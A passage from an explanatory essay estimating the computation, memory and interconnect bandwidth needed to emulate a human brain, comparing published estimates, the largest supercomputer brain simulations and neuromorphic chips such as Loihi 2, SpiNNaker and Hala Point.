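The ranges overlap because the amount of computation needed depends on how accurate the result has to be. The Izhikevich model's behaviour can change with the length of the time step, so a modeller who wants precise spikes has to use shorter steps, which removes much of the model's apparent computational advantage over Hodgkin–Huxley.

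Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computation for two versions of each brain. The simpler version has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose current rises and fades. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken with use and recover over milliseconds to seconds, as living ones do. If the computer updates everything at every step, one modern GPU provides enough arithmetic for a worm or fly brain, a mouse brain needs a small cluster, and a human brain needs one of the largest clusters in existence. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of the same work, gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 operations a second for a mouse and about 10^19 for a human. Updating 10^14 synapses 10,000 times a second, at ten operations each, gives the same human figure.

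Neither version includes the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, or the brain's non-neuronal cells. A human emulation built to either specification could not remember anything new. The figures also cover only running a finished model. Fitting the model to experimental data could take much more computation, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

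### Matching the brain's abilities

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 is lower than most of these figures, partly because he was estimating the computation needed to match the brain's abilities rather than to emulate the brain. He used four methods.

The first, which he trusts most, is to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to preserve its abilities. He estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations per spike. He thinks the same range could plausibly cover learning and working out when each neuron fires, and that the brain's other signals would add comparatively little.

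The second method is to take a part of the brain whose function engineers can already reproduce, and scale up the computation it needs to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. This is weaker evidence, since the retina may not be typical of the brain, and recent neural-network models of retinal cells take far more computation than Moravec estimated.

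The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. A 2016 estimate that Carlsmith cites is more than twice as high because it uses too low an energy per bit.

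The last method estimates the brain's computation from how much its neurons communicate. AI Impacts estimated that neurons pass 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 messages a second between them. If the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a supercomputer, it performs roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the ratios are similar, and there is no obvious reason they should be.

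Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. The odds are his own judgement, made after talking to more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another.

How well these estimates apply to emulation depends on the method. The retina estimate doesn't apply, because software can do the retina's job without modeling retinal cells. The first method is much more relevant, since it models each neuron and the signals it sends. But it can leave out anything that doesn't affect how well a generic brain performs, and Carlsmith explicitly excludes continuity with a particular person's identity. An emulation of one person would have to preserve whatever makes that person's memories and temperament distinctive, and nobody knows whether that requires more detail.

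### The case for a higher figure

The blog post *On Kurzweil's estimates of computer power required for mind uploading* (2013) argued that the usual figures were far too low. It stressed that nobody designed the brain, and compared simulating one to simulating the weather. Neurons affect each other through ordinary synapses, electric fields, direct electrical junctions and support cells called astrocytes. The post suggested that a model might have to divide the whole brain into cubes 50 nanometres wide and update each one 10,000 times a second, at 100 operations per update. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 10^19 such cubes, so the model would need about 10^25 operations per second.

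The multiplication is right, but the post gives no evidence for the size of the cubes, and the total depends very strongly on it. Cubes 500 nanometres wide would reduce the total to 10^22. Weather models also work with averages over large volumes of air, without tracking individual molecules.

At 10^25 operations per second, the model would perform over a thousand times as many operations as Landauer's principle allows the brain itself. This is consistent with the post's main claim that simulating a brain takes far more computing than the brain does. But most of the arithmetic would go toward describing the brain's matter rather than anything the brain computes. A model that does the same job with less computation may well exist, though the physics doesn't show how to find it.

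Carlsmith argues that whatever happens inside a cell can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the cell sends out. A model that receives the same inputs and sends the same signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Strictly, such a model would simulate the neuron, but a network of them could still emulate the brain at the level of whole neurons. The computation needed then depends on how complicated the relation between a neuron's inputs and outputs is.

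The computation that some neurons perform may be very complicated. Synapses that are close together on a dendrite and active at about the same time can produce a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects, so a branch can do some computing before the signal reaches the cell body. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of one large cortical cell. The network that Carlsmith describes had seven layers with 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 at distinguishing milliseconds with a spike from those without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and it accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Carlsmith estimates that this and similar networks need 10^7 to 10^10 operations a second per cell. If all 86 billion neurons needed such a network, the total would be about 10^18 to 10^21 operations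 a second.

That total is probably too high. The researchers were predicting the behaviour of a detailed computer model of the cell, not a living cell, and they fed it random inputs. A smaller network might also have succeeded. In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a detailed model of a different cortical cell the kind of input it might receive in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function to the sum. Dendrites may be capable of complicated behaviour that ordinary input rarely triggers. The difference between the cells may also help explain why a simpler method worked, and neither study examined the cerebellum, which contains over half the brain's neurons.

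Results from real neurons don't settle how much computation an emulation needs. One integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted about 60 percent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, and 82 percent of those of an interneuron, which mostly connects to cells nearby. But the experimenters injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. A two-compartment model that also received current in a dendrite matched about half the spikes, or 72 percent after allowing for the cell's own variation between trials. No one can yet record all the inputs arriving at a living neuron's dendrites, so no one can test how well a model predicts the neuron's response to them.

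### Why much of the detail may not matter

The best argument for a lower figure is that brains are noisy. Synapses often fail to release their transmitter when a spike arrives, and random processes shift the timing of spikes. In a large simulation, Izhikevich and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman altered a single spike among millions, and within half a second the whole network was firing in a different pattern. Thought must depend on features of brain activity that survive such small disturbances, because otherwise a brain could hardly function from one moment to the next. An emulation should therefore be able to ignore details whose effects are smaller than the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this standard, and count a model as an emulation if it behaves within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

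This argument works better against the bottom rows of the roadmap's table than the middle ones. Noise swamps the position of a single molecule, but leaving out the average concentration of a hormone would push millions of neurons in the same direction, and those errors would add up rather than cancel as random ones tend to. Calculating an average concentration takes little computation, because one number can serve a large volume of tissue. Most of the roadmap's 10^25 for the metabolome comes from tracking 100 substances separately in each of 10^16 tiny compartments, and a model that needs only regional averages would avoid nearly all of it.

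The experts Carlsmith consulted disagree about how much biological detail to assume is necessary. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding more. Others start with the cell's full complexity and want evidence before leaving anything out. There is too little data on what most circuits do for either side to provide that evidence, so their estimates differ.

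### What existing machines can run

In 2020, a processor that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 operations a second. Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, started with 100,000 H100 processors that each perform about 10^15 operations a second, for a theoretical peak of 10^20. El Capitan, a supercomputer built for scientific work, reaches 1.7 × 10^18. Dividing each requirement by a machine's speed gives the best real-time factor the machine could achieve if it never waited for data. A factor below 1 means the model runs faster than a living brain.

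| Model of a human brain | Operations per second | El Capitan | Colossus, 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, event-driven, middle case | 6 × 10^15 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |
| Five-compartment neurons with ion channels | 5 × 10^17 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Spiking, event-driven, high case | 10^18 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Spiking, every synapse updated at every step | 10^19 | 6 | 0.1 |
| A deep network for every neuron, highest cost | 10^21 | 600 | 10 |
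| Roadmap's electrophysiology | 10^22 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Roadmap's metabolome, or a 50-nanometre grid | 10^25 | 6 million | 100,000 |
| Roadmap's protein distribution | 10^30 | 600 billion | 10 billion |

The two machines' speeds aren't strictly comparable, because El Capitan's is for 64-bit numbers and Colossus's is for 16-bit ones. Sixteen bits should be plenty for synapses, since Carlsmith guesses that eight would be enough. But sixteen may be too few for ion channels, whose state changes so little in a tenth of a millisecond that rounding could erase the change. Simulating the channels at higher precision would reduce Colossus's advantage.

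The first premise holds for every spiking model in the table if we count only arithmetic. Seven H100s could do the arithmetic for the middle case in real time, but their memory could hold only a small fraction of the model. At its theoretical peak, Colossus could run a model with nearly 1,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron in real time. Actual simulations run well below peak speed, mostly because processors spend much of their time waiting for data, but the spiking models leave a wide margin for that.

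The premise becomes doubtful at the roadmap's electrophysiology level. An emulation could still run 100 times slower than real time, but a year of its life would take a century to compute. Companies have since opened larger clusters, and one with ten times the arithmetic speed would cut that to ten years. To compute one second of brain activity, Colossus would need more than a day at the metabolome level and about 300 years at the protein-distribution level. Limited arithmetic speed is therefore a strong reason to wait for better chips only if an emulation has to track the brain's chemistry compartment by compartment.

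## Memory and communication: what conventional supercomputers have shown

The Colossus cluster has enough arithmetic capacity to update all 10^14 synapses of a human brain model 10,000 times per simulated second while running ten times faster than a living brain. But reading the synapses from memory would make the model run at least 24 times slower than the brain. If a synapse takes up 8 bytes, each of the cluster's 100,000 H100 processors has 8 gigabytes of synapses to read. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 2.4 milliseconds, while the model needs a pass every 0.1 milliseconds to keep up with a living brain.

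Event-driven simulation avoids most of this reading, but delivering the spikes is difficult too. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find which processors hold its target neurons and send each of those processors a message. The processors then look up the strengths of the synapses and add them to the target neurons' running totals, which are scattered across memory. To run at the speed of a living brain, the computer may have to do all this within a tenth of a millisecond.

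### Storing the synapses

A synapse's record needs at least a strength and the address of the neuron it acts on. Four bytes can barely hold both. If 5,000 processors share 86 billion neurons, each processor holds about 17 million, so a neuron's address on its processor takes 25 of the 32 bits, which leaves 7 for the strength. Eight bytes leave room for a more precise strength and the spike's travel time.

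| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Bytes per synapse | 4 | 8 |
| **Memory needed** | **0.4 petabytes** | **8 petabytes** |
| H100 processors, at 80 gigabytes each | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| B300 processors (a newer Nvidia chip), at 288 gigabytes each | 1,400 | 28,000 |

The high case would exactly fill the memory of Colossus's 100,000 processors, leaving no room for the neurons. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so it could hold the low case 13 times over but not the high case.

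Neurons need little memory by comparison. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment has about four variables, so five compartments for each of 86 billion neurons need about 7 terabytes at 4 bytes per variable. Modeling ion channels and dendrites adds a lot of arithmetic but little memory until a model has hundreds of compartments per neuron.

Working software needs more than 8 bytes per synapse. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. That is up to 25 bytes per synapse, including the tables that route spikes and the temporary memory used to build the network. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would need about 40,000 such GPUs, and 10^15 synapses would need 25 petabytes, several times the fast memory of El Capitan or Colossus.

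One way around the shortage is to regenerate the synapses instead of storing them, as Izhikevich did. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can do this with a pseudo-random number generator. The generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, so the program can recreate a neuron's connections whenever it needs them. This saves memory but requires more arithmetic, for which the machine has spare capacity. Like Izhikevich's method, it can't reproduce a copied brain's wiring, and the machine would still have to store any synaptic strengths changed by learning.

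### Fetching strengths and delivering spikes

An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A synaptic event takes around ten operations and requires reading at least 4 to 8 bytes, so the processor can use less than 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity and spends the rest of the time waiting for data.

At an average of one spike per neuron per second, the computer has to read 0.4 petabytes of synapse records a second in the low case and 8 petabytes in the high case. If the data came in one continuous stream, this would take about 120 H100s in the low case and 2,400 in the high case. But as Feng and colleagues explain, a program can store one neuron's outgoing synapses side by side, while the neurons they act on are spread across memory. A GPU moves data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so changing one neuron's total means reading a whole block and writing it back.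 Moving those 64 extra bytes each time a spike reaches a synapse raises the requirement to about 2,000 H100s in the low case and 21,000 in the high case.

Both figures are still well below the number of processors needed to hold the model in memory. Memory capacity therefore determines how large a machine an event-driven model needs, and spreading the model over thousands of processors makes communication harder.

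Feng and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node has its own processors and memory. Each neuron in the model has about 1,160 synapses, so if its targets were scattered at random across the nodes, every spike would have to reach about 1,100 nodes. At one spike per neuron per second and 4 bytes per message, each node would have to send about 20 gigabytes a second.

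A node's network connections can carry 200 gigabytes a second, but they approach that speed only with packets of several kilobytes. The average spike message in the simulation was 357 bytes, and Feng and colleagues calculate that messages of this size would use about 4.4 percent of a link's capacity. Each node could then send only about 9 gigabytes a second, less than half of what a real-time simulation requires. Placing connected neurons on the same node would reduce the traffic, since much of the brain's wiring is local.

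The software bundles messages heading the same way, passes the bundles from node to node and re-sorts them at each stop. It also uses the time a spike takes to travel along an axon. The average delay in the model is about 76 time steps, so a node can send many spikes early, and the receiving node holds them until they are due.

The shortest delay is a single step, however, so before each step every node must confirm that it has received all the spikes due then. The nodes can do this by exchanging messages in pairs, then repeatedly combining the results in pairs, which takes 15 rounds with 18,432 nodes. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link, so the check takes at least 16 microseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the checks alone would add 0.16 seconds to the time needed to simulate each second. If the shortest delay in a model is 1 millisecond, the nodes can exchange spikes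 once every ten steps, which cuts the added time tenfold.

Processors can spend much more time waiting for each other than exchanging messages. None can safely start the next step until the slowest has sent its spikes, so processors simulating brain regions that fire more often and have denser connections delay all the others.

A similar problem arises inside each node. Two spikes may reach the same neuron in the same step, and if two processor cores add them to its total at the same moment, one addition can overwrite the other. Programs usually prevent this by making one core wait. Feng and colleagues instead divide the memory in advance so that two cores never write to the same place at once.

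Zanichelli and colleagues rank memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth ahead of raw processing power as bottlenecks. They cite studies from 2014 and 2020 that found problems of this kind. The 2020 study found them in every type of neuron model it examined.

The imbalance has grown. Peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by about 110 and interconnect bandwidth by about 29. Memory capacity has also fallen behind. El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

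### The largest simulation runs

The figures for the first two runs below are the ones usually quoted. All the runs used conventional processors or GPUs.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sequoia, an IBM Blue Gene/Q | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Simple spiking | About 1,500 |
| 2013 | K computer, Japan | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | About 2,400 |
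| 2022 | Fugaku, Japan | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Spiking | – |
| 2022 | Fudan University's GPU cluster | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 65 to 119 |
| 2025 | Fugaku (mouse cortex) | 9 million | 26 billion | Ion channels, hundreds of compartments | 32 |
| 2025 | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Single-compartment spiking | – |
| 2026 | LineShine, China | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | – |

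IBM's run used Compass, a program that simulates the company's TrueNorth chip. The simulated network had six times as many neurons as a human brain but only about 260 synapses per neuron, so it was less like a brain than its neuron count suggests. The K computer ran a randomly connected network in NEST, a widely used simulator. That network was much smaller but had about 6,000 synapses per neuron, which is within the range of estimates for a real brain.

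RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, describes its 2022 run as the world's first human-scale simulation. The model covered the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, and reproduced two of the rhythms found in a resting brain. It had 45 billion neurons, a little over half as many as a human brain.

#### Fudan University's Digital Brain

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The computing time less than doubled while the firing rate more than quadrupled, so a large part of the computing time did not depend on the number of spikes.

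The amount of arithmetic can't explain the delay. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same platform, gives the cluster's peak speed as 126 quadrillion operations a second. At 40 operations per neuron per millisecond and 10 per synaptic event, the arithmetic for one second of activity at the lower firing rate should take about 0.05 seconds. The run took over a thousand times as long. Lu and colleagues attribute the long running time to memory access and the volume of spikes the GPUs had to exchange.

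Lu and colleagues gave each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs in most of the brain and 100 in the cerebellum, which comes to 23.9 trillion connections. Their published synapse total is almost exactly double that. They may have counted each connection twice because a connection can act through two types of receptor, such as a fast and a slow one. By either count, the network has far fewer synapses than a human brain.

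The cluster's GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than 5 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses. Golosio and colleagues say that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses.

#### A detailed mouse cortex

The 2025 run on Fugaku used far fewer neurons and modelled each in much more detail. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model covers 86 connected regions and draws on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that the whole cortex ran no more than 32 times slower than real time. He said that much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower.

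The neurons are biophysically detailed, as described, but their dendrites are simplified. The simulator's developers, Neulite, say they used "perisomatic" models, which in the Allen Institute's usage have active ion channels only at or near the cell body. The dendrites pass signals along passively, so they can't produce the strong responses that clustered inputs can trigger in a living dendrite.

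Arkhipov estimated that a whole macaque brain, with about 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku at this level of detail, but it might run too slowly to be useful. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse simulation used 145,728 nodes, or about 60 neurons per node. A macaque brain has nearly 700 times as many neurons. If the computing time grew in proportion, one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours to simulate. The real figure could be lower, because with so few neurons per node, the mouse simulation probably spent much of its time on communication.

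#### JUPITER and LineShine

Golosio and colleagues forecast that the European supercomputer JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Futurism's article about the project, *Computer Brain*, also describes the full simulation as still to come. The largest network the researchers ran on Leonardo in their study had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

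To predict the memory needed for larger networks, researchers had four GPUs each build their share of a network as though thousands of others were building the rest. This tests whether the network would fit in memory, but no spikes travel through it, so the test is little help in predicting how fast the network would run. The predicted size is plausible because they estimate that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, and JUPITER has almost twice as many nodes and more memory per GPU.

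The method also made setting up a network much faster. In a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, set-up time fell from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation itself was hardly faster than before and still ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

The LineShine run is the largest of the recent ones. Feng and colleagues report that it sustained 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1.1 percent of the peak speed of the nodes it used. The mouse cortex simulation reached less than 2 percent of Fugaku's speed. When they enlarged the network and the machine together, the simulation kept 91 percent of its efficiency, so communication did not overwhelm the larger machine. Their abstract gives no real-time factor, so the efficiency figure doesn't show how fast the simulation ran compared with a real brain.

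The nodes have a combined memory of 10.6 petabytes, enough to store 100 trillion synapses individually, even at 25 bytes each, although more than half would have to go in slower memory. A copied brain with that many synapses could therefore fit, but it would probably run slower than one whose synapses the machine can regenerate.

### What the runs leave out

These runs show that supercomputers can hold and simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain, which was still an open practical question in 2011. The wiring of those networks resembles a brain's only statistically.

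The Digital Brain began with MRI scans of one of its authors. The scans divided his brain into about 24,000 small cubes, with an average of 3.6 million neurons in each, and gave estimates of how strongly the cubes were connected. The program then generated the individual connections at random, based on those estimates. This type of scan can't show which way a connection runs. LineShine's model also starts from MRI data. Models built from a synapse-by-synapse map are far smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) mentions one of the fruit fly brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

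Matching brain activity is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Digital Brain's resting activity had a correlation of 0.93 with the author's brain scans, but Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model to follow those scans. In a visual task, where they used his scans to set the input to the model's visual area, the correlation across the brain averaged 0.53. These scans measure blood oxygen, which reflects the combined activity of millions of neurons over several seconds, so very different patterns of spikes could produce the same scan.

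Better fitting would require many more runs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* argues that large spiking models are poorly suited to fitting individual people or testing many parameter settings, because each run takes so much computation. Lu and colleagues fitted a smaller network and then drew the full-sized network's parameters from the resulting distributions.

The models also leave out processes that brains depend on. Neither the Digital Brain nor the mouse cortex model can learn by changing the strengths of its synapses. The Digital Brain also omits the time spikes take to travel, and the mouse model has no neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. Arkhipov warned that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated that emulating a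 human brain would take something like an entire data centre. It said this was probably a few decades away, partly because researchers would still have to infer what many of the neurons do.

Existing machines have enough memory for a human brain model with simple neurons and about 10^14 synapses, but not for one with 10^15 synapses at the 25 bytes per synapse that current software uses. Speed is a more serious limitation. At the Digital Brain's best real-time factor, a year of simulated life would take 65 years to run. Researchers could still learn a good deal from a few minutes of activity in a copied brain, but Cannell's plan to raise an artificial cortex from infancy would be impractical, since a twenty-year upbringing would take 1,300 years.

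## What neuromorphic machines deliver

*Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists neuromorphic machines with up to 5.2 billion artificial neurons, about 6 percent of the number in a human brain. The machines have a much smaller share of a brain's synapses. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons but at most 128 billion synapses, about 0.13 percent of the low estimate for a human brain.

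The third premise is that engineers already have working designs that keep memory next to computation, and could build a brain-sized machine by making more of them. Such designs exist. The number of chips needed to emulate a brain depends mostly on how many synapses fit on each chip.

### How the chips work

A neuromorphic chip divides its neurons among many small cores, each with its own memory. Intel's Loihi 2 has 128 cores, and each core has 128 kilobytes for its neurons' synapses. When a neuron fires, its core sends a packet to the cores that hold its target neurons. The packet contains an address that specifies a chip, a core and an index number. The receiving core uses the index to find a list of synapses in its memory, then adds each synapse's strength to its target neuron's total.

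This processing is event-driven, so a quiet network runs quickly, but the memory beside each core is small. According to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), a core can run up to 8,192 neurons, or fewer if they need more memory. With 8,192 neurons, a core's 128 kilobytes of synapse memory comes to 16 bytes per neuron.

Loihi 2 and IBM's TrueNorth have digital circuits designed for spiking neurons. SpiNNaker, which Furber's group built, is also digital, but it runs its neurons as software on ordinary low-power ARM processors, 18 to a chip. Running them as software makes the neuron model easier to change.

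BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version built on a whole silicon wafer runs 10,000 times faster than a brain. But an analogue circuit can model only one neuron at a time, while a digital core can work through thousands of neurons in turn.

### The main machines

Most of the largest figures for neuromorphic machines are capacities their developers have announced, and few come from running a brain model of that size.

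| Machine | Process node | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Real-time factor | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip | 28 nm | 1 million | 256 million | 65 milliwatts | – | Designers' figures |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 130 nm | 77,000 | 300 million | About 580 watts | 1 | Measured |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 5.2 billion | – | – | – | Announced |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | – | 512 circuits | 131,072 | – | – | Design capacity |
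| Loihi 2, one chip | Intel 4 | 1 million | 120 million | About 2.3 watts at most | 0.05 to 5.8 with a fly brain on 12 chips | Capacity announced, speed measured |
| Hala Point, 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | Intel 4 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 watts at most | – | Announced |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 Darwin-III chips | – | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts | – | Announced |

*IzhiRISC-V* (2025) gives the TrueNorth and Loihi 2 capacities, and the Hala Point figures are Intel's own. The totals for Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University developed and also calls Wukong, are from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). SpiNNaker's power is calculated by multiplying the 0.6 microjoules it used per synaptic event by the event rate in that run, about 960 million a second. The largest SpiNNaker system has 235 million neurons.

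DeepSouth, an Australian machine, uses commodity chips instead of custom neuromorphic ones. Commodity chips include field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Kudithipudi and colleagues mention DeepSouth as one of several such systems but leave it out of their neuron counts.

Neuron counts have grown more than synapse counts in newer chips. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that the first Loihi chip has 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. Loihi 2 has nearly eight times as many neurons but slightly fewer synapses.

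### Scaling up Hala Point

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point*. But when all its neurons are in use, Hala Point has room for only about 111 synapses per neuron, compared with at least 1,200 in a human brain.

The number of Hala Points needed for a human brain therefore depends on what they have to match:

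| Requirement | Machines | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^14 synapses, at Intel's stated capacity | 780 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^14 synapses, at 4 bytes each | 22,000 | 56 megawatts |

The 75 machines in the first row could hold less than a tenth of the brain's synapses. The 780 in the second row would contain about 900,000 chips and use two megawatts, much less than a big supercomputer. Holding 10^15 synapses would take ten times as many machines and ten times as much power as in the second row.

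The third row is higher because Intel's stated capacity assumes very small synapses. Hala Point has 140,544 cores with 128 kilobytes of synapse memory each, or about 18 gigabytes in total. For 128 billion synapses, that is little more than one bit each. One bit can record whether a connection exists, but it can't also store a strength and an address. The low estimate for a conventional computer was four bytes per synapse. Neuromorphic chips can use less by storing shorter local addresses or by letting synapses share a record, so 22,000 machines is a rough guide and not a minimum.

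Neuron counts are a poor way to compare machines. Matching the brain's neurons would take 43 Darwin Monkeys or 75 Hala Points, but matching 10^14 synapses would take about 1,000 Darwin Monkeys or 780 Hala Points.

TrueNorth looks much better on power. About 390,000 TrueNorth chips could hold 10^14 synapses, and at 65 milliwatts each they would use only 25 kilowatts. But each TrueNorth neuron can receive only 256 inputs (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*). An average human neuron needs at least four or five times as many, and some need far more.

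A machine can also reach a very high neuron count by not storing its wiring. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) lists an earlier simulator that ran 20 million to 2.6 billion cortical neurons in real time on a single FPGA. The upper figure is more than twice Hala Point's capacity. The simulator generated its connections from repeating patterns, so it could not have stored the specific wiring of a copied brain.

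### One model on many machines

The best comparison of actual performance uses Potjans and Diesmann's model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, an average of 3,880 per neuron. Its neurons are simple integrate-and-fire neurons that fire about three times a second. They are wired at random, with connection probabilities taken from experiments on rats and cats. When the model appeared in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute.

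It is small enough to run on very different hardware with a realistic number of synapses per neuron, which makes it a useful benchmark. A run counts only if it reproduces the statistics of a reference simulation, including the neurons' firing rates and how strongly their spikes are correlated. Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023. Later results appear in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024) and *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

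| Year | Hardware | Process node | Real-time factor | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 conventional computers | 22 nm | 2.5 | 9,900 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 130 nm | 20 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 12 nm | 1.8 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with new software | 130 nm | 1 | 600 |
| 2022 | Two conventional computers | 7 nm | 0.53 | 480 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 5 nm | 0.27 | 74 |
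| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 28 nm | 0.05 | 48 |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 10 nm | 0.79 | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 7 nm | 0.044 | 13 |

The energy figures aren't strictly comparable. Some include the whole system, while the figure for the Graphcore processors leaves out the host computer.

SpiNNaker's first result was disappointing for a machine designed to run in real time. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes and colleagues (2019) give the energy use for that result as 5,900 nanojoules per event, somewhat above Senk and colleagues' figure. Earlier reports for SpiNNaker had given 20 and 110 nanojoules, so the realistic model used at least 50 times as much energy as they suggested. The main problem was how the software divided the neurons and synapses among the cores. A year later, better software made SpiNNaker 20 times faster on the same chips.

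A GPU was still more energy-efficient than the improved SpiNNaker, and by 2023 another GPU was also nearly four times faster. But SpiNNaker's 130-nanometre chips were several generations older. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as energy-efficient as SpiNNaker. It would then use 60 nanojoules per event, slightly less than the 2023 GPU. They also found that the speed of conventional processors has improved roughly in line with transistor density. SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems are faster than this trend predicts for chips of their age, which is good evidence that a brain-like layout helps.

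GPUs also face a limit that smaller transistors won't remove. The GPU program GeNN starts four separate operations in each time step of 0.1 milliseconds, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. These starts add up to at least 10 microseconds per step, so GeNN could not run the model more than about ten times faster than real time.

The Graphcore processor, an AI chip not designed for spiking models, holds the speed record. Each processor has 1,472 cores and, much like a neuromorphic chip, places memory beside each core, in this case 624 kilobytes. Schöfmann and colleagues stored every synapse in that memory and ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time. Their result supports Cannell's claim that memory should sit next to computation, but suggests that custom neuromorphic circuits are not essential.

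The results for scaling up are less encouraging. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread the model over eight processors instead of four, the speed-up fell from 22.7 to 15.6, because communication between chips took more time than the extra cores saved. A larger model would keep more cores busy, so the loss might be smaller. Storing 10^14 synapses in the same way would take about 1.3 million processors, and nobody has tested this kind of communication at anything close to that scale.

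#### The energy bill for a brain

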